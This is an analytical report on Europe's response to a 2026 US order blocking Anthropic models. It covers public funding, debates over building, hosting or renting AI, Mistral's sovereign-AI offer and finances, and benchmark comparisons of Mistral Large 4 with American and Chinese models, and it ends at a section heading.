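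In August the German federal government raised its funding for an AI gigafactory from about €800 million to €1 billion, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). This is the clearest increase in German public funding after the block. The money pays for computing capacity, which does not by itself create a German frontier model. Private investment was already larger, at about €12 billion for large data-centre projects in 2025 alone, according to the government-appointed Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz.

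On 2 November the German government presented a new AI roadmap, which was intended to make the country a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and narrow the gap to the United States and China, according to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger wanted to quadruple AI computing power by 2030. He also wanted the state to act as an "anchor customer", placing large early orders so that young companies could show investors a steady income, dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026) reported. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised more infrastructure and computing capacity at the same event, according to *Digitalgipfel* (2026).

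The opposition Greens wanted more and, in their motion of 2 July, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026), asked the government to push for at least €100 billion for AI and related technology through the EU's next long-term budget. Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis proposed a fund of the same size, led by France and Germany (Chandler), but neither proposal had funding.

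### Build, host or rent?

European experts and officials agree that the June order exposed a weakness, but they recommend different remedies. Some want Europe to train its own frontier models, while others want it to focus on data centres and open-weight models. A third group wants Europe to use the best American models more widely and prepare for interruptions.

#### Training European frontier models

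Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", referring to the aircraft maker that European countries built together to compete with American industry. The Decoder reported that she wanted joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin also thought Europe had to develop and operate its own capable models, because the US could switch off American ones at any time and for opaque reasons.

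The French council made the most practical version of this proposal. It wanted European countries to reserve part of the computing power they help pay for, on machines such as Jupiter in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, for frontier research. It warned against building only applications and assuming that somebody else will always supply the models. The US block in June undermined that assumption for hosted models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks relying on others is also unsafe for open-weight models, because nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing them, so he wants Europe to have several developers of its own.

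Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not think this will work. He thinks Europe cannot develop models like Mythos 5 or Fable 5 in competition with the United States, and that more investment is not the answer. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen named some of the obstacles, saying that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years and that Europe lacked both large data centres and the electricity to run them. German power generation had fallen back to its 1985 level.

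Europe is also short of experienced AI developers. The French council conceded that, apart from Mistral, AMI Labs and a few others, France offers developers little opportunity to work at the frontier. It saw a chance to recruit foreign developers in the United States whom the order had locked out of their employers' models, but that chance probably shrank once they regained access.

Röttger is probably right about the next few years. If Europe triples its data-centre capacity only by 2030, a European laboratory is unlikely to match the American leaders before then, since they will keep improving too. A long-term programme could still be worthwhile as insurance in case nobody publishes strong models any more, but it would need far more money than France or Germany has promised, and it would not protect anyone from a US order next year.

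#### Data centres and open-weight models

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so Europe could run open-weight models on its own machines long before it could train a frontier model. The research service notes that small language models can run on ordinary computers and large ones on powerful local servers.

This approach also suits the many uses that do not need the best model. The German Greens see more promise in small, specialised models for industry, where German companies have valuable data of their own, than in competing to build ever larger ones. Lennart Kuhn of DFKI thought European providers could do well on data sovereignty, legal compliance and control over infrastructure. He told Kaufmann that whether Mistral could soon overtake the Americans was not the key question.

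The French council warned that if American technology companies use most of the capacity of Europe's new data centres, much of the value will go outside Europe. A rule reserving some capacity for European users would deal with this, but it might put off the investors the Commission hopes to attract.

Hein's warning is more serious here because this approach depends on somebody else's decision to publish. If developers stopped publishing, Europe's copies would slowly fall behind, which would matter most in cyber defence. The French council noted growing distrust within the US government of open-weight models and a discussion in Congress that might lead to limits on sharing weights.

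#### American models with a fallback

Röttger proposes securing access through contracts, tying it to investment in data centres and backing it with credible threats in trade policy. This would give European companies the best tools now, instead of making them wait for European ones. During the June shutdown, a company that had kept one of Anthropic's older models ready could have continued most of its work at slightly lower quality.

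The threats are essential to this plan because a contract with a provider does not bind the US government. Europe needs to be able to withhold something Washington values, which might be access to the European market or to sites and power for American data centres. Nobody has tested whether the EU would carry out such a threat, and the Commission's mild statement of 14 June gives little reason to expect that it would.

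Geiping argued that AI is becoming part of ordinary economic life, and that a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could badly damage an economy whose processes no longer work without strong models. Faster adoption would therefore give Washington more leverage, unless companies prepared fallbacks at the same time.

That preparation takes more than a second subscription, because a company would need to have installed and tested its substitute before losing access. Birchall (2026) noted in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, an article for European executives, that the order came with little warning. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that high fees for moving data and incompatible systems make it very hard to leave American cloud platforms. Boost sells an alternative, but the problem he describes is familiar.

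For most organisations, the sensible course combines the last two approaches. An insurer in Munich can use Fable 5 for its daily work and keep an open-weight model on its own servers for urgent claims. This fits the definition given in June by Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, who said that sovereignty requires the ability to use critical technology during a conflict but not self-sufficiency. The EU's package would also help this approach most, since the package mainly supports computing capacity and the purchase of cloud services.

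### Did the block change policy?

There is little evidence that the June order changed votes, budgets or contracts, although European politicians often call it a turning point.

There is no sign that the block changed any vote. The European Parliament debated the sovereignty package in Strasbourg on 16 June (AK Europa, 2026), but the package was already two weeks old and the debate ended without any known new commitment. The Greens' motion in the Bundestag cites the order as a wake-up call, but a motion is only a request. The Greens had already made one of its central demands, a full inventory of Germany's digital dependencies, in November 2025.

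The block may have helped Parliament get answers from Anthropic. According to IAPP, the company had declined an earlier invitation but sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, to a hearing of the internal market committee on 14 July, where MEPs questioned Europe's reliance on American AI. The United States had already lifted the controls by then, and the hearing did not change any law.

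Of the spending announced after the US order, France's €655 million is the most likely to have been influenced by it. Lecornu announced the money four days after the order and used the cut-off to justify it. But he was speaking on the eve of VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris that French governments often use for announcements, and ministries are unlikely to have planned that much spending in so short a time. The order may have increased the sum or made it easier to defend. Showing this would require an earlier draft of the plan with a lower figure, and none is public. The evidence for an effect on German spending is weaker still, because the extra €200 million came two months later and went to a gigafactory programme that was already under way.

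The most concrete contract change is the end of the DGSI's work with Palantir. Lescure mentioned it as part of the answer when Albertini asked about the block, and joked that France was "unplugging" the company. But an intelligence agency needs time to choose and vet a replacement for software that handles secret data, so the decision was probably well advanced by 12 June. The Assistant for civil servants had also been trialled before Lecornu announced its extension.

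In the same month, however, Chandler reported that the French defence company Thales had signed a partnership with Google Cloud to develop a "sovereign cloud" for Germany. Such a service may protect data well, but its customers would still depend to some degree on American technology. A government as concerned about the kill switch as the June speeches suggest would at least want to know which parts of the cloud would keep working if Washington ordered a cutoff.

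The order probably sped up some announcements and made existing plans easier to win support for. It gave supporters of the package an example that voters could understand, which no impact assessment had provided. A larger effect could show up in decisions such as the final text of the cloud act, the French budget for 2027 and the EU's next long-term budget.

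## Mistral's offer of AI under European control

French politicians who want an alternative to American AI usually mean Mistral. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Timothée Lacroix, an old college friend, and Guillaume Lample, who came from Meta. Mensch told a parliamentary hearing, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), that their time at large American companies had convinced them that a few firms would dominate the market. Mistral began with about 15 people, mostly researchers, and had 1,000 employees by May 2026. It published the weights of its first model for anyone to use, which Mensch described as a way of displacing established companies.

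Mistral sells its models in two ways. Some customers send requests to models on Mistral's machines and pay by the token, a unit of a few letters or a digit. For one model, Mensch quoted €1 per million tokens sent in and €3 per million generated. Other customers install the software on machines they control, and pay for a licence and for engineers to adapt the software.

### Mensch's two-year warning

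Mensch warned about American control of AI well before Anthropic received its order. According to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*, he objected at London Tech Week in 2025 to American companies "having the keys" to their models. On 12 May 2026, a month before the order, he told the National Assembly under oath that France would become a "vassal state" unless Europe acted within two years.

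The two-year deadline was mainly about electricity. Mensch put France's surplus at about 90 terawatt-hours a year and expected American companies to buy most of it for their data centres within two years, before European demand for AI had grown enough to justify similar investments. Later buyers would have to wait for new power stations. He also argued that a country that sold its power to American data centres would lose most of the value, along with the profits that pay for research, because electricity makes up only about 10 per cent of the cost of producing a token.

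In July Mistral urged France to reserve cheap power for European AI companies (Chang, 2026). Mensch had already told the deputies that EU rules requiring neutral access to electricity do not allow this.

His forecasts of demand are less convincing. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10 per cent of its payroll on AI, and Mensch assumed that all of Europe would do the same within three to four years, at a cost of about €1 trillion a year. Later in the hearing he multiplied 400 million people by €10,000 and got €8 trillion, but the correct result is €4 trillion. Even the lowest figure assumes that ordinary employers will spend on AI as an AI company does, and Mensch sells the product whose sales he is predicting. But his point about electricity doesn't depend on demand that high, only on American companies being able to afford to reserve sites and power sooner than European ones.

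Mensch also argued on security grounds that essential services need AI that nobody can cut off, and said that armies now use AI in their command centres. He considered it unthinkable to let Mythos scan the French army's code, because France could never undo that kind of dependence.

Mensch told Nolan that the June order was "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". He was largely right about the security argument, since Washington stopped a hosted model abroad without notice. But the order did not support his two-year deadline, because it had nothing to do with electricity or data centres.

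Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejected the "kill switch" interpretation. Whether the order was justified or misguided, he wrote, it was not a deliberate move against Europe (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). He is probably right about the motive, but customers lose the service whatever the motive. Motive matters more for predicting how often this will happen, because a government that reacts to an occasional security scare will interrupt service less often than one that uses access as a bargaining tool.

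Mensch has since added commercial arguments. In July he warned companies that providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, remarked that the pitch "ends at Mistral's door". In October Mensch said that Europe would get only "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI. The head of DeepL, a German translation company, agreed that "we need our own models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*.

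### The offer of 11 August

Two months after the order, Mistral published *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, announcing several services. Most of its customers already ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. The new services are mainly for customers who want Mistral to run the models for them.

The simplest option lets a customer choose whether its requests are processed in Europe or the United States, which helps with rules about where data may go and shortens response times. Mistral makes an exception for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the region. A hospital or defence company would need to know who those subcontractors are and what data they receive.

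Mistral's priority service, still in preview, offers higher usage limits. It costs 1.75 times the standard price and guarantees 99.5 per cent availability, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Mistral promises 99.9 per cent on its product page, *The frontier AI cloud*. Over a year, the lower figure would allow about 44 hours of interruption and the higher one about nine. Both guarantees are financial, so they entitle the customer to compensation for an interruption but don't prevent one.

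Mistral also opened its platform to other developers' open-weight models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers can use several models under the same regional controls without switching providers.

The most ambitious part is a coalition of customers to finance new data centres. Companies commit to buying computing capacity for several years, in the form of "European Compute Units", and Mistral uses those commitments to raise money and build. The first five members are:

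- ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines;
- Amadeus, a Spanish travel technology company;
- Capgemini, a French IT services company;
- Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution;
- CMA CGM, a French shipping group.

Lacroix told European Business Magazine that the five companies commit for about five years and cannot leave early. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* calls the arrangement a forward sale and notes that Mistral has not published the prices, quantities or delivery dates. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the plan the five have financed. The customers also take an unusual risk by committing to a supplier that has yet to build most of what they are buying.

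### One gigawatt by 2030

Mistral wants up to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity across Europe by 2030. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 in the United States, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, already had 946 MW. If Mistral reaches its target, it will have about as much capacity in 2030 as that one American site had in 2026.

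Epoch AI's figure is an estimate for a single site and counts only the power available to the computing equipment. Mistral's is a target for all its European sites together, and the company doesn't specify whether it includes cooling and other overheads. If it does, less than 1 GW will be left for computing. Mensch told the deputies that spreading capacity over several sites matters little for answering requests, but training a large model requires many chips close together. But chips are improving, so a gigawatt should power more computing in 2030 than it does today.

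Mistral is still far from its target of one gigawatt. It had a 40 MW training site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and planned to have a 10 MW inference site at nearby Les Ulis fully operating by the third quarter of 2026, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026). In May Mensch also mentioned 25 MW in Sweden and an 80 MW French site planned for 2027. The Next Web lists a 44 MW site south of Paris, backed by an $830 million loan, though this may overlap with the Bruyères-le-Châtel site. The next milestone is about 200 MW by the end of 2027, which would leave four-fifths of the gigawatt to build in the following three years.

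Mensch told the National Assembly that Mistral was aiming for a gigawatt by 2029, but the company now gives 2030 as its target. Meeting either date depends on power connections, permits and chips that other companies also want.

Money is the other constraint. Mensch estimated that a gigawatt of computing capacity takes $50 billion of investment over five years and can then bring in about $20 billion a year. At that rate, the 200 MW planned for 2027 would cost about $10 billion. By the end of May, Mistral had announced a €4 billion computing programme. It raised €3 billion from investors in September, but it has other uses for much of that money. It therefore needs long contracts from customers, because banks lend more readily against signed orders than against forecasts.

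### Revenue, valuation and contracts

Mistral has not published detailed accounts for 2026. In May, Mensch said the company was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but he did not make clear whether he meant total revenue for 2026 or the annual rate by December. Mistral was also spending €1 billion on research and development that year, so even if it met the target, its revenue would barely cover that spending.

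Mensch told the deputies that Europe accounted for 75 per cent of Mistral's revenue, including about 30 per cent from France, but Nolan reported in August that around 40 per cent came from the United States and other countries outside Europe. The non-European share may have grown in the three months between the two statements, or the figures may count different things. Both figures show substantial business outside Europe, which fits Mensch's wish to run a global company rather than a regional champion.

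The September funding round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, and the co-leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the round the largest equity round that a European technology company has completed. But Anthropic's valuation in June, about $965 billion, was some 40 times Mistral's new one.

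Mistral names more than a dozen large customers, including Airbus, HSBC, BMW, BNP Paribas, Stellantis and TotalEnergies. Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies provide about 20 per cent of the company's software revenue, and that about half of that comes from French bodies. Mistral works with the French armed forces, has a framework contract with Luxembourg's central administration and has signed a five-year deal to supply AI to France's nuclear industry. Its largest known contracts are with foreign companies. Microsoft has agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing capacity, and a collaboration with the Saudi company HUMAIN is worth hundreds of millions of euros, according to Mistral.

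### A bank with three arrangements

A bank in Madrid might use a language model to check payments for fraud and summarise loan files. It could rent an American model such as Fable 5, rent a Mistral model that Mistral runs in Europe, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The table shows how soon the bank would lose the service in each case.

| Arrangement | An order from Washington | A decision by the supplier | A halt in chip deliveries to Europe |
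|---|---|---|---|
| American hosted model | Stops within hours | Stops at once, or after the notice in the contract | Little effect, since the provider can use American data centres |
| Mistral model hosted by Mistral in Europe | Probably no immediate effect | Stops at once, or after the notice in the contract | Existing service continues; capacity runs short over months or years |
| Open weights on the bank's machines | Installed model keeps running | Installed model keeps running; new versions may stop | Installed model keeps running; repairs and growth become difficult over months or years |

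**The American hosted model** is the most exposed to US government decisions, as the June order showed. A halt in chip deliveries to Europe would hardly affect it, because the provider could run it on servers in the United States.

**The Mistral-hosted model** would have kept running in June, since the order named two Anthropic models and Mistral is a French company with its own models. But the bank must choose the European region, because American authorities can more easily reach machines in the United States. It should also buy directly from Mistral, because if it uses the same model through Microsoft's cloud, its supplier is Microsoft, which has to obey American orders.

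Washington could still put pressure on Mistral by stopping its chip supplies or sanctioning the company. Chips already installed would keep working, but the manufacturer might stop repairing them and updating their software. The bank would probably first notice that it could not get more capacity, and much later that the service was getting slower or less reliable. Mensch spreads the cost of a data centre over five years, a rough guide to how long the equipment remains useful.

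Mistral has the same power over its service as Anthropic has over Fable 5. It could withdraw a model, raise the price or go bankrupt, and the bank's contract would offer only limited protection. A European government might also intervene. Mensch told the deputies that export control rules apply to Mistral's defence work because AI has both civilian and military uses. A French order against a Spanish bank is very unlikely, but customers outside France would still be relying on a service under a foreign government's control.

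**The bank's own copy** gives the most protection, but the bank has to buy machines and hire engineers. A halt in chip deliveries would matter only when the bank needed repairs or more capacity. The bank also needs to check which models are open. Mistral's Medium 3.5 has open weights, but OCR 4, which reads scanned documents, is proprietary (Patience, 2026, *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*). A bank that used OCR 4 for its loan files would still depend on a licence from Mistral.

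The bank could also combine the last two arrangements by using Medium 3.5 on Mistral's servers day to day and keeping a copy on a few machines of its own. If the hosted service stopped, the bank could move its fraud checks to the copy and postpone the loan summaries. This fallback is Mistral's strongest practical advantage over an American hosted service, because the bank would already know how the model behaves on its own data, whereas a Fable 5 customer would have to switch to a different model.

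### What still comes from outside Europe

Mistral defines sovereignty as control over data, models, computing capacity and the systems in daily use. This definition does not require European chips, investors or suppliers, so a Saudi company can meet it as well as a French one. Mistral uses nearly the same definition in its announcement with HUMAIN.

#### Chips

All the graphics processors that Mistral lists for its cloud come from Nvidia. Without new ones, Mistral could not build its planned gigawatt of computing capacity. In May, a contributor to The Next Web argued that renting out such chips only reinforces an "illusion of sovereignty".

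Mistral acknowledges this dependence. In the hearing, Mensch asked whether Europe could compete without relying on foreign companies and answered "obviously no". He sees sovereignty as leverage that Europe gains by exporting some technology, because it can't bargain with its suppliers if it imports everything. Lacroix described the approach as "getting control where we can", a phrase Gerut (2026) used as a headline three days before the June order.

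This is a reasonable answer for the near term. A ban on chip exports would also hurt Nvidia and would give European customers months to adapt instead of hours. But only governments can use the leverage that Mistral can help Europe build.

#### Microsoft and the cloud

Microsoft announced a first multi-year partnership with Mistral in 2024 and owns a small stake in the company. In July 2026 the two agreed on a much larger deal. Microsoft will spend billions on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, and Microsoft's customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, according to Dastin in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft will also offer Mistral's models in its own products.

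This makes Mistral depend less on Microsoft's machines and more on its money. Patience reports that Microsoft tied its commitment to one generation of Nvidia chips, Vera Rubin, and to the pace of their production, instead of signing a fixed multi-year contract. He compares Microsoft to an anchor tenant, the large customer whose rent makes a new building affordable, and notes that it treats Mistral as one of several suppliers, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. If Microsoft lost interest after Vera Rubin, Mistral might have to find other buyers for a large amount of capacity.

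The deal is also in tension with Mensch's warning in May about American companies taking Europe's electricity, because some of the power that Mistral secures will now serve Microsoft. But Mistral owns the equipment and earns the rent, so more of the value stays in Europe than if Microsoft had built the data centre itself.

Mensch replies that the two companies are "closing the gap on the infrastructure side in Europe". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that combining American and European technology would provide "continuous and assured access". That promise is most credible for customers who run Mistral's models on Azure Local, Microsoft's software for a customer's own data centre. Azure Local can work with no outside connection, according to a joint press release by Microsoft and Mistral (2026). An American order could presumably end updates and support for a disconnected system,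 but Microsoft could not switch it off remotely.

#### Foreign investors

Besides Samsung, Mistral's shareholders include American venture capital funds, Nvidia and the investment arm of Salesforce. In May Mensch said that the venture funds owned less than 30 per cent. Mistral sold at most about 14 per cent of the company in the September round, partly to European investors and existing shareholders, so the balance probably did not change greatly. Mistral has not published the new ownership percentages.

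Investors cannot switch off a model themselves, and minority shareholders would struggle to force Mistral to do it. The greater risk is that an American company buys Mistral and places its hosted services within the US government's reach. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Mensch whether this could happen. He replied that Mistral turns down such approaches, wants to stay independent and plans eventually to list on the stock market. He said a founder who sells has in some sense failed. He also said he would have been delighted to take European funds instead of American ones, "but there weren't any".

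His explanation is plausible for 2023, and the September round suggests that European money is now easier to find. But his promise of independence is a statement of intent. A stock market listing would give Mistral access to more capital but could also let foreign buyers acquire its shares.

Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy, asked similar questions about Campus IA, a huge data centre project in his constituency south-east of Paris. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, is a major backer, and Nvidia is a partner. Mensch said that Mistral had only a very small stake and would rent part of the site, while large American cloud companies would use another part. The project's planned capacity of at least 1.4 GW should therefore not be counted as Mistral's. Mensch defended the foreign money by saying that nobody in Europe's capital markets could provide such sums, and noted that Bpifrance, the French public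 investment bank, has a seat on the board.

#### Chinese models

Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.2, so Mistral can run the model in France without sending customers' data to China, and neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government can switch it off. Mistral argues that customers can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and keep what they build with it.

That answers the worry about access, but only partly the worry about content. In May Mensch warned that without its own models, Europe would depend on American and Chinese choices and the biases that come with them. Running GLM-5.2 in a French data centre does not remove those biases. Customers can test for them and retrain the model, but nobody can find every hidden tendency by examining its billions of parameters. A bank that only wants help with routine programming may accept this risk, but a ministry that uses the model to draft public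 information should be more careful.

Hosting a rival's model also suggests that Mistral's own models do not offer everything its customers want. Mensch admitted in June that "we do not yet own the best language models", though he claimed the gap was shrinking.

### Did customers move because of the block?

No company appears to have said publicly that it left an American provider for Mistral because of the June order. Businesses rarely announce such changes, so some may have switched quietly, but the known deals are weak evidence of a shift.

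Investors were interested in Mistral before the order. On the afternoon of 12 June, hours before Lutnick's letter, *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was in talks to raise about €3 billion. The final terms in September were almost the same. The block may have helped to close the round, but it did not noticeably raise the valuation.

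The August coalition may not have been a customer response to the US block, because Mensch had already named ASML, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM as customers in May. ASML was also Mistral's lead investor in 2025, and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, which has political reasons to support the company. Luis Maroto, the head of Amadeus, gave the clearest hint of a link to the block when he listed "operating continuity" among his reasons for joining, though he did not mention Anthropic.

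Microsoft's deal came only five weeks after the order. Dastin writes that the order made technological independence more urgent in Europe, and Patience thinks Microsoft is designing its services so customers do not depend on a single model provider. But a contract worth billions takes time to negotiate, and Microsoft also needed more computing capacity in Europe.

The evidence of interest is better than the evidence of purchases. Catenaa reports that Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Mistral's Canadian competitor Cohere, told Bloomberg TV that Cohere had received a "huge" number of enquiries since the ban. Mistral declined to comment on the ban for the same report. When Brian Hall, Mistral's new marketing chief, announced his move in June, he thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position.

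Fable 5's return after 18 days may partly explain the lack of visible switching. A large bank can take months to approve a new AI supplier, so many companies that enquired in June would still have been comparing offers when Fable 5 returned. The block may also have led some of them to add Mistral as a second supplier while keeping their American one. That would bring Mistral new revenue without any customer leaving Anthropic.

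## How Mistral's models compare with the American and Chinese ones

A bank that takes on Mistral as a second supplier needs a model that can do the work when the American one is unavailable. Mistral's strongest model, Mistral Large 4, came out in October 2026. Overall, it scores far below the best American models on independent tests and well below the best Chinese open-weight model. It does better in programming and cybersecurity than its overall score suggests.

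### Mistral Large 4

Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) and *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) describe the same model, Mistral Large 4. Mistral used ML4 as an unofficial short form of the name. It launched a preview on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets feedback on the results. The downloadable version is therefore better at programming than the preview that reviewers tested in early October.

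Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), it has 128 "experts", or specialised parts, and sends each token through four of them plus one that all tokens share. This reduces computation but not memory use, because every expert must stay in memory in case the next token is sent to it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, so a hospital that wants its own copy needs a server with many expensive processors.

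Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres. The training took about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that the cluster was a 10-megawatt site in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Mistral had trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 processors of an older type. Its other 2026 releases, such as Small 4 in March and OCR 4 in June, were smaller or more specialised.

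The licence lets anyone download, modify and use Large 4 commercially, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. A bank, for example, can run its own copy without asking Mistral. If Mistral's hosted service failed, though, the bank could rent Large 4 only from a cloud provider that already had Mistral's permission.

Mistral lists a price of $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, currently reduced by half. Prices per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer. Nolan reports that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the model's biggest flaw. Mistral says the final version generates 30 per cent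 fewer tokens on one programming test, which would narrow a fourfold gap but not close it.

Mistral promotes the model mainly for programming, cybersecurity, finance and law. Before publishing the weights, it gave selected security companies and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions on cyber work so they could look for dangers.

### What the indexes measure, and the scores

Most independent scores for Large 4 come from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Its Intelligence Index averages nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the tests as mostly text-based and in English. Since version 5, introduced on 27 October, 60 per cent of the index has relied on questions or answers that are kept secret, so developers cannot easily train their models on them.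 The company's separate Progress Index places models from different years on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Large 4 does not seem to have a published score on this index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model five points behind the leader on 1 September, compared with an average gap of eight.

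Maier gives the released Large 4 a score of 26 on the Intelligence Index, tenth of the 23 models compared. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis' November page for the model. The table also includes scores from the Progress Index, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models on 3 December.

| Model | Origin and access | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Progress Index |
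|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | American, hosted | 65 | 368 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | American, hosted | 58 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | American, hosted | 57 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese, open weights | 46 | 337 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | Chinese, open weights | about 32 | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | French, open weights | 26 | – |
| Amazon Ergo | American, open weights | – | 323 |

Mistral claimed performance "competitive with the strongest open-source models globally", which was arguable in early October. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the model scored 38 on the older version of the index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Its score fell to 25 on the new version, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated French news summary. The claim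 became hard to defend when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, six days after Mistral's release.

The extra three weeks of training raised Large 4's overall score only from 25, for the preview, to 26. Mistral reports that the model rose from 28 to 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test that makes up a tenth of the index. That improvement alone would add about 1.3 points, roughly the whole increase, so the extra training probably made Large 4 much better at programming without improving it much elsewhere.

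### How many months behind?

Raschka converts such gaps into time by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days before 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323, which Claude Fable 5 reached at its launch in June, 177 days before 3 December.

Since 4 November, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download Kimi, which scores higher on the Progress Index than Fable 5, the model Europeans lost access to in June. The index covers general ability, so a higher score does not make Kimi a replacement for Mythos 5's cyber skills.

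Raschka gives no figure for Large 4, but his data allow a rough minimum estimate of its lag behind closed models. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The weights were probably out by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed Kimi K3 as an open model capable of valuable work. If so, a closed model, almost certainly an American one, had reached Kimi K3's level by about 18 May. Large 4's preview scored below Moonshot's open model in October, and the final version's overall score is barely higher. So an American company had probably passed Large 4's present level by mid-May, more than five months before Mistral published the weights and six and a half months before early December. The real lag may be considerably longer.

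The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. On 1 September, Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. On version 5, the gap grew to 12 points, or to 26 counting only models whose weights were already public, which excludes Kimi K3.1 Pro. Le Fil IA reports that 12 open models lost between 12 and 16 points in the change, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The open models' developers may have tuned them to the old public tests, but the drop does not prove this, because Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests with harder ones.

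Release dates affect the estimates too. A model's lag grows by one day every day, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's went from 64 days to 93 within a month although the model had not changed. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The evidence on Large 4 supports no estimate more precise than a lag of about half a year or more.

### Which work suffers from the gap?

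#### Office and document work

The gap probably matters little for routine office tasks. Mozilla analysed data from METR, a research organisation that rates AI models by the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, which means they can handle tasks a little over half as long, or about seven hours when the closed model manages 12. It concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours.

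That is slightly generous, since a model fails half the time on tasks near its limit, and METR's tasks are mostly software work. But summarising a loan file or drafting a letter takes a person minutes or an hour, far below the limit of either kind of model. With a lag of half a year, a town hall would have last spring's AI, which could already do these tasks.

The Intelligence Index is of limited use to the town hall. Its office section, in which models produce finished files, automate business software and answer questions about long PDF documents, makes up only a quarter of the total. The tests are also in English. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, and an office in Lisbon may care more about good Portuguese than about physics. The office would have to test on its own letters whether Large 4 writes better Portuguese than Fable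 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

#### Long software tasks

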